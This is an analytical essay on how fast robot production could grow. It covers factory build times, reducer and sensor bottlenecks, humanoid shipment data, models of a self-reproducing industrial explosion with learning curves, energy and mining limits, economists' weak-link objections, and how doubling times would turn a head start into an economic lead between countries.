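In the cases considered most comparable, the shock multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same ratio applied to robots, quadrupeds would double every 5 to 8 months, and mature types such as arms and drones every 10 to 16 months.

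For humanoid robots, they assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has slowed to nine months. Three years of faster growth would bring output to 10 to 30 million a year.

The method assumes that a shock speeds up fast-growing and slow-growing industries by the same factor. Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold, which is faster than any of the six cases. If robots instead grew at the rates those industries reached, output after three years would be between 0.5 million and 20 million. Six cases are too few to show which method is better, but reaching the top of the 10 million to 30 million range would require faster growth than in any of them.

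### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, so conversion saves the most time where new construction is slow.

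Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space required from RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory built by the American firm Agility. It has 70,000 square feet and currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. Assuming it reaches 60% of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They expect about 40,000 people to build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

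The estimate that 120,000 workers could make 10 million robots a year assumes a lot of learning, because it allows only 24 hours of work per robot. RoboFab plans to have 500 workers, so at 6,000 robots a year each robot would take about 170 hours. On an 80% learning curve, getting from 170 hours to 24 would take nearly nine doublings of cumulative output, so the first factories in the expansion would need several times as many people per robot as the estimate assumes. But even at RoboFab's ratio, 10 million robots a year would need about 830,000 workers, slightly fewer than American airframe makers added in three years. Finding people would probably not be the main obstacle for a country that made robots a priority.

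### The parts that run out first

Cameras, bearings and batteries are already made in quantities far beyond what robots need, but reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which go into joints such as the thighs, and Denain and Rivière count six in each humanoid. That caps output at 500,000 humanoids. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, and at four per robot the cap is the same. The limits for the scarcest parts are:

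| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

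These ceilings assume that robot makers get all the parts the world produces, but other buyers, such as makers of industrial arms, would compete for them.

If reducer output expanded, other parts would soon run short, much as materials ran short once new aircraft factories were built. Making 1.25 million humanoids a year would take all of today's output of torque sensors and encoders. Making 10 million would take 20 times today's output of planetary reducers, 8 times that of torque sensors and encoders, and about twice that of servo motors. Denain and Rivière note that little data has been published on the less scarce parts and that actual output is probably higher.

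More complex robot hands could tighten the limit. The current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such hands, and better software sometimes makes up for simple grippers.

Reducers are still much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres, they need no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already undercutting the established Japanese makers. Under current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. After a demand shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year.

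Combining factories and parts, they give these ranges for the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

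The humanoid ranges are lower than the wartime comparison suggested because firms would spend much of 2028 building capacity. The middle range is still ambitious. Output would have to rise from 200,000 to between 5 million and 10 million in three years, or 2.9- to 3.7-fold a year, which is within the range of the American wartime cases. But if output hardly rises in 2028, it would have to grow five- to sevenfold in each of the next two years, which none of the six industries did. The lowest range would need only 2.7- to 3.9-fold growth in each of those two years.

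### A billion robots a year

Todd's 2025 estimate is far higher. It is based on how many robots the car industry could make if it switched to building them. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that half the capacity would be lost in the conversion, which gives 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might get there in under five years.

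Todd's cost figures are consistent with this. At his 20% learning rate, a robot's cost falls to about $10,000 when production reaches 10 million a year, and to about $2,500 after a further 6.6 doublings, at a billion a year. He separately estimates $2,000, based on a robot containing about a tenth of a car's materials, with an allowance for hard-to-make parts.

The speed is much harder to defend. Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year, more than twice the rate of wartime synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Epoch AI's comparison. Todd himself notes that reaching a billion would take 17 years at a doubling every year, a rate Tesla sustained for many years with cars.

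Weight may also be the wrong way to convert one factory's output into another's. Todd's figures imply that a converted plant makes about nine robots for every car it used to make. Denain and Rivière found that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, nearly the same as their estimate for robots. If floor space limits a plant's output, converting every car factory in the world would give about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Robots are small, so later factories should make more of them per square foot, but the RoboFab target doesn't show this yet.

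Readers raised other objections when Todd shared the article on a forum under the title *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One argued that a humanoid has many more joints than a car and needs lighter materials, so each kilogram might take twice as much processing. Todd agreed that he should have included this factor of two, but said he only meant his estimate to be right to within a factor of ten, and that many robots would be lighter than he had assumed or not humanoid. Another reader pointed out that people would still want cars. Todd answered that converting half the plants would still give 0.5 billion robots. Together, the two corrections cut his estimate from 840 million to 210 million.

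Todd also mentioned a claim he had seen but could not yet assess, that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's lithium production. This seems too pessimistic. Optimus draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so it needs a 2.4 kilowatt-hour battery to work for eight hours. A billion of these batteries would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than the 2 billion that Denain and Rivière give for current world battery output. Using ten times current output would take roughly 20 kilowatt-hours per robot, enough for nearly three days without charging. Still, the world's battery industry would have to roughly double, which is a large job, and replacement batteries would add to the total.

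Rare earths are a more worrying case. A commenter warned that humanoid robots need more rare earths and computing hardware than cars do, and that data centres already strain the same supply chains. Todd replied that he was keen to explore bottlenecks but gave no estimate. A reader of the original article argued that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck and that everything depends on the layers of suppliers below it. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

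The journalist Timothy B. Lee has a similar view. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, he expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a prototype that matches a human body and 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. The two disagree mainly about when that period starts. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once production is under way, but he thinks that robots that break down after a week will not sell, and that nobody can predict when they will become reliable. Cotra thinks today's robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, in which case growth in production has already begun.

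### Production at the end of 2026

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole of 2025. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) takes this figure from the research firm Counterpoint, which counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The rise in the monthly rate from the first half to the third quarter implies that shipments double about every eight months. At that pace the yearly rate would pass 200,000 in late 2027, as Denain and Rivière assumed, and would reach the limit set by today's reducer supply in the autumn of 2028.

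Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, 22,000 from Counterpoint and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counts only Chinese makers. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC's estimate that China's shipments were over 19,000, or 77.9% of the total, which implies about 24,000 worldwide. The gap between the lowest and highest counts equals about five months of growth, so it matters little to a forecast for 2030.

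How buyers use the robots matters more. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 13% to manufacturing (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). The manufacturing share amounts to fewer than 3,000 robots. Production has grown quickly without the kind of demand that Todd and Epoch AI have in mind, so its growth rate is weak evidence of what would happen after a real shock.

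Tesla is building capacity ahead of that demand. In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had begun early production of its Optimus robot at Fremont, California, and had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expects the line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, and that he expects the first shipments to customers in 2027.

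A million a year is about 15 times the world's current rate. It would take twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, by Denain and Rivière's count of parts, so Tesla will need new suppliers, its own reducer plant or a design that uses fewer of them. Musk's timetable covers only the production line, and at Willow Run most of the delay came after the building was finished.

### Which delays AI could shorten

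AI could help most with work done on paper. Ford had to redraw the B-24, and modern software could do much of that work far faster. AI could also design jigs, compare suppliers, schedule deliveries and trace faults as a new line starts up. Refitting a plant also depends on knowing which of its existing tools are still usable, which is mostly searching and checking.

Building a factory takes 6 to 9 months in China and at least 24 in the West, although the physical work is much the same. The difference gives a rough measure of how much time better organisation can save. If AI could bring Western projects to the Chinese pace, they would finish about three times as fast. But some of the gap comes from permits and local opposition, which better plans do not remove, and some from China's network of nearby suppliers, which takes years to build.

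Know-how is a harder case. Lee thinks that if every employee in the chip industry vanished, leaving only machines and textbooks, restarting the plants could take decades, because so much depends on settings that nobody wrote down. Cotra replies that AI companies will have a strong incentive to train models on this knowledge, and that more capable models could rediscover it by experiment. Those experiments would still take factory time, because they use real machines and materials.

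Other delays are physical. Someone has to make the grinding machines that cut reducer gears, ship them and run them in. Production of such machines can grow a great deal, but not quickly. American machine-tool makers raised their yearly output 50-fold during the Second World War, and it took them years. Durability testing is also slow. A joint that wears out after 10,000 hours of use takes about 14 months to fail if it runs day and night. Engineers can overload parts to make them fail sooner, but they then have to guess how long the parts would last in normal use.

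One commenter on Todd's forum post imagined a superintelligence running the whole expansion. It would spend a week planning how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and people and machines would spend six months carrying out the plan. The commenter expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up over the human pace was plausible, and in his article he guessed two to ten times.

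The lower end of Todd's range, a twofold speed-up, looks realistic. It would cut China's 6 to 9 months for a complete factory to 3 to 4.5 months. A tenfold speed-up would leave 18 to 27 days, less time than the fastest wartime builders took to put up an empty building. That would require new building methods or robots doing much of the construction, not just better planning.

Starting early can save time without any of this. British and French orders gave American aircraft makers a head start of about a year, and Tesla is making a similar bet with its Fremont line. If AI companies or governments expect a jump in demand for robots, they could pay now for extra reducer plants and the machines inside them, though the demand might never come.

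## What happens if robots build robots

In the forecasts discussed so far, people build and run every factory. If robots could do that work, this year's robots would help build next year's, and the number of robots would grow like savings at compound interest. Davidson and Hadshar call this loop an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note published to get feedback.

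In their account, AI first directs human workers, which brings the one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output. Robots then take over the physical work until factories need no human workers. The network of mines, smelters, machine shops and assembly plants can copy itself as a whole, because it makes both the robots and the machines that make them. If technology stood still, this network would double at regular intervals. But production gets cheaper with experience, so each doubling should take less time than the last. Eventually much smaller machines would take over, since small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones.

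The loop works only if robots build robots faster than they wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as a threshold. The stock of robots grows by itself when

(r/δ)·e^(K·a) > 1

where r is the number of robots that each robot builds in a year, δ is the share of robots that retire each year, a is the size of the stock, and K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the stock grows. Suppose that K is zero and each robot builds a quarter of a robot a year. Robots that last three years replace only 75% of themselves, so the stock shrinks however large it is. Robots that last five years replace themselves 1.25 times over, and the stock grows. A robot that broke down after a week, as Lee fears early models might, would have to build 52 others a year just to keep the number steady.

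### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and AI that can control machines as well as people control their bodies.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar mistakenly print both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) At that rate, factories take about 2.1 years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Running them day and night should more than make up for the cost of the labour that robots would replace, and better management by AI might make them two to four times as fast. That brings the estimate down to a year or less.

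The 2.1 years is the time a factory takes to pay for itself. If the owners put new machines to work as soon as they are ready, compounding shortens the doubling time to about 69% of the payback time, or 1.4 years. Wear lengthens the doubling time, because some of each year's output has to replace old equipment.

The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot does six times as much work, because it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would then do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

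Davidson and Hadshar think that five months is too short for two reasons. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for factory space, because manufacturers spread the cost of a building over many years. If they normally spread it over ten years, the charge would be ten times as large for a robot population that doubled in one year. A doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think that both problems fade at a doubling time of about two years. In that time a robot earns $480,000, which roughly covers a fivefold rise in the charge even if factory space were the robot's entire cost. They guess that cheap AI engineers would then halve the cost again, which brings the second estimate to about a year as well.

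They rightly trust this method less than the first, because a robot earns $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce. Once there are millions of robots, the price of an hour's work falls, and the payback time in dollars gets longer even if the factories work as before.

Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling time "on the order of a year" in their main text, but at "a few years" by the end of their appendix. For comparison, the latest doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, while sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

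### How learning shortens each doubling

If robots and the machines that make them become twice as cheap to produce, the same factories can build twice as many in a year, and the doubling time halves. So if cost halves after every n doublings of output, the doubling time also halves after every n doublings. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected values of n from other industries. The first two columns below are theirs, and the other two follow by arithmetic:

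| Sector | Doublings of output needed to halve cost (n) | Equivalent learning rate | Time for all doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 50–7% | 2–15 years |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 50–24% | 2–4.1 years |
| Energy | 2–10 | 29–7% | 3.4–15 years |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 29–13% | 3.4–7.7 years |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 29–7% | 3.4–15 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 4.8 years |
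| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | 1.03 years |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar took the figures for chemicals, hardware, energy and other industries from Nagy and colleagues. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues and measure research effort. Using them for robots means assuming that research doubles whenever the robot stock does. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar excluded chips as an outlier and chose a range of 1 to 5.

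The last column needs some explanation, because it gives a finite time for an endless series of doublings. If the first doubling takes T years, the second takes T·2^(-1/n), the third T·2^(-2/n) and so on. Each is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the total is

T / (1 − 2^(-1/n))

The bottom of this fraction is the learning rate. The whole series therefore takes the first doubling time divided by the learning rate, so a one-year start and a 20% learning rate give five years. Within the range that Davidson and Hadshar chose, it unfolds like this:

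| n | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold rise) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 12 months | no end |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months | 7.7 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 46 days | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

Output cannot become infinite after 4.8 years, so the rule must fail before then. At n = 1 it has failed by the tenth doubling, because nobody could rebuild the world's factories in 17 hours. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves a similar result for a model economy that learns from the data it generates and reinvests in capital. The model's output becomes unbounded in finite time, but its equations contain no limits on materials or on how fast anyone can build.

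If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, every total triples, and the series for n = 3 lasts 14.5 years.

### How much of the output goes back in

These figures assume that the owners reinvest everything. Davidson acknowledges that only about 20% of output is reinvested today. If that continued, growth would be five times slower, and the series would take 10 years for n = 1, 24 years for n = 3 and 39 years for n = 5.

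Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks reinvestment is low today because a new factory is useless without workers to staff it. Robot workers would remove that limit. Owners who consumed half of their output would also soon fall behind those who reinvested it all. If full reinvestment gave a growth rate of 0.8 a year, owners who reinvested everything would have more than twice as much capital as the others after two years.

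Binder also did the most careful check of the one-year estimate, in a 2026 series of essays called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each one uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. From these Binder calculated the fastest rate at which an economy that automated all labour could grow while using today's production methods. The growth rates convert into these doubling times:

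| What the estimate includes | Plants run at today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Plus delays in building and installing | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes $30,000 for each robot, but even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the central case, the doubling times in the second row would rise only to 2.1 years at today's hours and 1.5 years around the clock. Adding the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which the simpler estimate left out, does not make the doubling much slower. The two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder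 and a colleague with suggesting their method, and both estimates use data from the same agency.

Binder's figures are for an economy that already produces the fastest-growing mix of output. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of the total, compared with 1% today, and construction 20%, compared with 5%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the move from today's economy, using the output of electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the economy's size. If plants run around the clock, utility output takes about 2.4 years to double when new capital starts work at once, and about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. Even if people consume 80% of the economy's output, the first doubling takes under six years without delays.

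This may explain why Davidson and Hadshar wrote both "a year" and "a few years". A mature robot economy might double in about a year, but getting there from today's economy takes several years. If the first doubling takes four years, and the second would take two without learning, a curve with n = 3 lengthens the series from 4.8 years to nearly 12.

Binder's latest summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives similar estimates, with a doubling time of roughly a year (20 months if owners reinvest half of their output) after a first doubling that takes several years. These estimates assume no new technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the doubling time falls to between four and eight months if factories drop offices and other facilities that only people need, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that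 used more labour and less equipment. For example, a 1947 steel mill employed far more people per ton than a modern one but used less machinery, which suits an economy where labour is cheap.

### Construction delays

Cheaper machines shorten a doubling only if factories can also put them to work quickly. Binder illustrates this with a one-industry economy in which new capital takes L years to start producing. If the economy would grow at rate r without any delay, its actual growth rate g satisfies

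g = r·e^(-g·L)

Suppose that the delay is six months and the doubling time without it would be one year. Making the machines cheaper then has this effect:

| Cost of machines | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 16 months |
| A tenth of today's | 1.2 months | 3.7 months |
| A hundredth of today's | 4 days | 7 weeks |

The hundredfold fall in cost shortens the doubling time only about tenfold. Everything that starts work in the next six months is already under construction, so output cannot become infinite in finite time, and the same is true for any fixed delay, however short. Halving the cost therefore halves the doubling time only while doublings take much longer than construction.

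Robots could shorten the delays too. Binder thinks robot crews could finish large plants in three to six months. Owners spend the money gradually, so the average dollar would then start earning after only two or three months. But concrete takes time to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip plants need months to raise their yields. Each of these sets a minimum delay that a learning curve fitted to cost doesn't capture.

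### The slowest part of the loop

Davidson and Hadshar point out a weakness in their own extrapolation: robots are only one part of the network that has to copy itself. If buildings, power lines or some type of machine has a flatter learning curve and no good substitute, it will hold back the rest. Suppose that 10% of the cost of copying the network never falls, and the other 90% halves with every three doublings. The first ten doublings take only slightly longer, 4.9 years instead of 4.4. But no later doubling can take less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, so growth settles at that pace instead of speeding up without limit.

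The curves also come from industries that people ran, and AI might learn more from each robot than people did. A one-time tenfold gain in learning per robot would cut the series for n = 3 from 4.8 years to about 2.2. But automation could also flatten the curve, as Hirschmann found for machine-paced work, and a learning rate of 10% would lengthen the series to ten years.

Part of the historical fall in cost also came with the passage of time, and faster production would not by itself speed up that part. In the wartime data of Lafond and colleagues, experience alone cut labour hours by 14% per doubling, equivalent to n = 4.6, but cut unit costs by only 4%, equivalent to n = 18. That is far outside the range that Davidson and Hadshar chose, and at n = 18 the series would take more than 25 years. The true n for robots is probably lower than 18, because AI could speed up some of the time trend.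 But the wartime figures are a reason to treat n = 5 as a middle value instead of the slow end.

### Energy

A robot factory also has to produce the power its copy will use. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, and argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself any faster. The limit is slightly looser than that, because new panels can start powering the production of more panels at once. A one-year energy payback therefore allows a doubling every 8.3 months, and a four-year payback allows one every 2.8 years. These figures assume that all the power goes to making more panels and none to mines, steelworks or robots.

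Binder's figures confirm that energy is the tightest constraint with present technology. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a power industry built on today's solar panels needs 1.6 years to recoup its inputs, compared with about a month for machine-tool makers. An economy that ran entirely on such panels would take at least 17 months to double, whereas one that kept burning fossil fuels could double every seven months.

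Another reader replied that nothing in physics requires an energy payback time of a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and can double in a few days. Binder worked out how much engineers could shorten the payback time without copying plants. Much of a solar panel's weight is there to make it last 25 years, which is of little use in an economy that doubles every few months. A thin panel designed to last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could have a payback time of about ten days. With the factories that make the panels and the delays in supplying them included, Binder finds that the energy system could double in between ten days and a month.

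Nobody has built such a system. It depends on perovskite panels, a thin and light type that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale, and Binder designed it with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The design still shows that the energy payback of today's panels may not limit later systems. Binder leaves open whether the rest of the economy could keep up, since robots and chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels do. Even if energy were free, the economy's doubling time with today's methods would fall only from seven months to 5.5, because the next-slowest industries would then limit growth.

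### Raw materials

Mines are slow to open. One critic of Davidson and Hadshar cited averages of more than ten years to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years to plan the mine and get permits, and 2.6 years to build it. Davidson replied that a three-year building time does not limit the economy to one doubling every three years. If robots double every year, miners can build eight times as much capacity in each three-year cycle as in the one before, which is feasible because mines are a small enough part of the total.

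The reply works if miners are willing to invest for demand eight times larger than they can see. The British government took a similar risk with aircraft factories in the 1930s, but private mining companies rarely do. If they wait for prices to rise, the shortage will last for most of a building cycle. AI might help by forecasting demand convincingly, or by running the mines and the robot factories as one business.

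The cost of mining poorer ores matters less. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that extracting metals such as copper and nickel would take two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first few doublings. This would lower the economy's growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18.

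Davidson replies more broadly that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found new deposits and substitutes whenever a material became expensive. But they did so while the economy grew by a few percent a year, which gave them decades to adapt. This is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles in a year, although the robots could also help dig and test substitutes. Binder's short-lived solar panels would face shortages early, exhausting known reserves of iodine and caesium once they supplied about five times the power the world uses now. However, seawater contains much more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

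### Thirty doublings ahead

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how fast robots could be doubling by the time they fill the earth. They assume that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots, or more than 12,000 per living person, if each used as much energy as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so production would have to grow by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings.

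With n = 5, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six days. With n = 3, it would fall to nine hours, and with n = 1, to a small fraction of a second. The last result is impossible, which casts doubt on the other two because they use the same method. No factory record discussed here comes close to spanning the range of this extrapolation. Boeing's B-17 run, one of the longest, covered fewer than 13 doublings of cumulative output.

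The answer also depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes more than half a million robotic arms a year, and they share many parts with humanoids. If the count starts at ten million machines instead of 100,000, only seven orders of magnitude remain, and the doubling time with n = 5 falls only to about two weeks, rather than to six days.

Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. A critic asked why evolution should limit machines, any more than a cheetah sets the top speed of a car. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Engineers might do better than evolution, but fruit flies cannot build an economy, so robots could double faster or slower than the comparison suggests. Davidson still takes such speeds seriously, and in the January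 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings.

An engineer who read Binder's series suggested a simpler way to speed up production, which is to make the machines smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times faster when everything is five times smaller. He estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in five weeks, and that its owners could later convert the small machines into full-sized ones. Ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, so they would limit how fast the shop could copy itself.

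### The dispute over explosive growth

Some forecasters expect a faster expansion than Davidson and Hadshar do. Kokotajlo found their estimate similar to the AI 2027 scenario but guessed that it was two to four times slower, which would put a comparable first doubling in AI 2027 at three to six months instead of a year. Davidson thought the two forecasts were not far apart.

Most growth economists are much more skeptical. They mainly argue that production consists of many tasks that need one another, so the tasks that nobody can automate hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, mainly because it moved work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at each task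 has grown at least three percentage points a year faster. But as machines do more of the work, the tasks left to slowly improving people increasingly limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of these weak links are gone.

The resulting forecasts are far below an industrial explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports from an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30%. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13% annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30%. Binder's economy, with plants running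 around the clock and everything reinvested, would grow by about 80% a year.

Both positions rest on nearly the same arithmetic. Suppose every product needs 20 equally demanding tasks and AI automates 19 of them. Workers can then move to the last task, and output can rise 20-fold before it needs more people. If AI automates only ten, output can at most double. Binder uses the first case to argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not stop an industrial explosion, because 20-fold growth would leave time to automate them. Jones and Tonetti expect the economy to stay closer to the second case for a long time.

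Binder's reply too quickly assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is tuning a chip plant or repairing the machines that grind reducer gears, an accountant would need years of training to be of any use. The number of specialists would then limit growth. Firms could train more, but not 20 times as many in a year.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, which weights each product by its price and so can understate a physical boom. Chips, for example, have become millions of times better while the computer industry's share of the American economy has stayed below 5%. If robots made houses and machines very cheap, GDP would increasingly consist of whatever stayed expensive, such as care by other people. Binder counts physical output, so the number of factories could double every year or two while GDP grew much more slowly.

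Growth models with weak links can still produce explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which this happens if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is therefore a forecast that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology more than about economics. This is mostly right for physical output. The input-output tables make it unlikely that a fully automated industrial economy would take 20 years to double, even with costly energy and high consumption. But the tables don't show when robots will be able to do the last few tasks, and the weak-link models are the better guide until then.

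## What faster production would do to economic and military leads

An industrial explosion would start in some countries before others, and the value of a head start depends on how fast output is growing. Take two countries of equal size with the same technology, one of which starts a year earlier. If output doubles every year in both, the leader stays twice as large as its rival. In general, a lead of L years makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as large, where D is the doubling time in years:

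| Doubling time | Six months ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times as large | 1.19 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 4,100 times |

Binder estimates that the first doubling from today's economy would take roughly four years, allowing for realistic building delays. At that pace, a country that started a year before its rival would be only 19% larger. Kokotajlo's guess for AI 2027 is a first doubling in three to six months, which would make the early starter 4 to 16 times as large as its rival.

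The lead widens if doublings get shorter with experience. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every n doublings. The leader's size relative to its rival is then:

| Years since the leader started | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 3.3 |

With n = 3, the leader's output has grown 187-fold after four years and the rival's 18-fold. The ratio between them can't keep growing like this. If construction delays stopped the doubling time from falling below 3.7 months, the ratio for a one-year lead would level off at about 9.5.

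The ratio also grows only while the rival cannot use what the leader has learned. If, from the third year on, the rival copied every improvement as it appeared, the two economies would grow at the same speed and the ratio would stay at 3.7.

A one-time gain gives a lead that mostly ends when the rival gets the same tools. Suppose AI management raises the leader's output tenfold a year before it does the same for the rival. Both countries begin with buildings and equipment worth three years of ordinary output and invest 20% of what they make. In that year the leader adds two years' worth of ordinary output to its capital, and the rival adds a fifth of a year's worth. When the rival catches up on AI, the leader loses its tenfold advantage in output and is left with about 1.6 times as much capital as the rival.

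Cost leads are even smaller. On an 80% learning curve, a country that has made twice as many robots as its rival has costs only 20% lower, or 11% lower if learning spills over between the two as strongly as it did in memory chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

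If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. American output is about eight times British output, for example, and would stay that way. If growth instead speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger economy grows faster and eventually produces nearly all output.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning. The United States and its allies already have that much.

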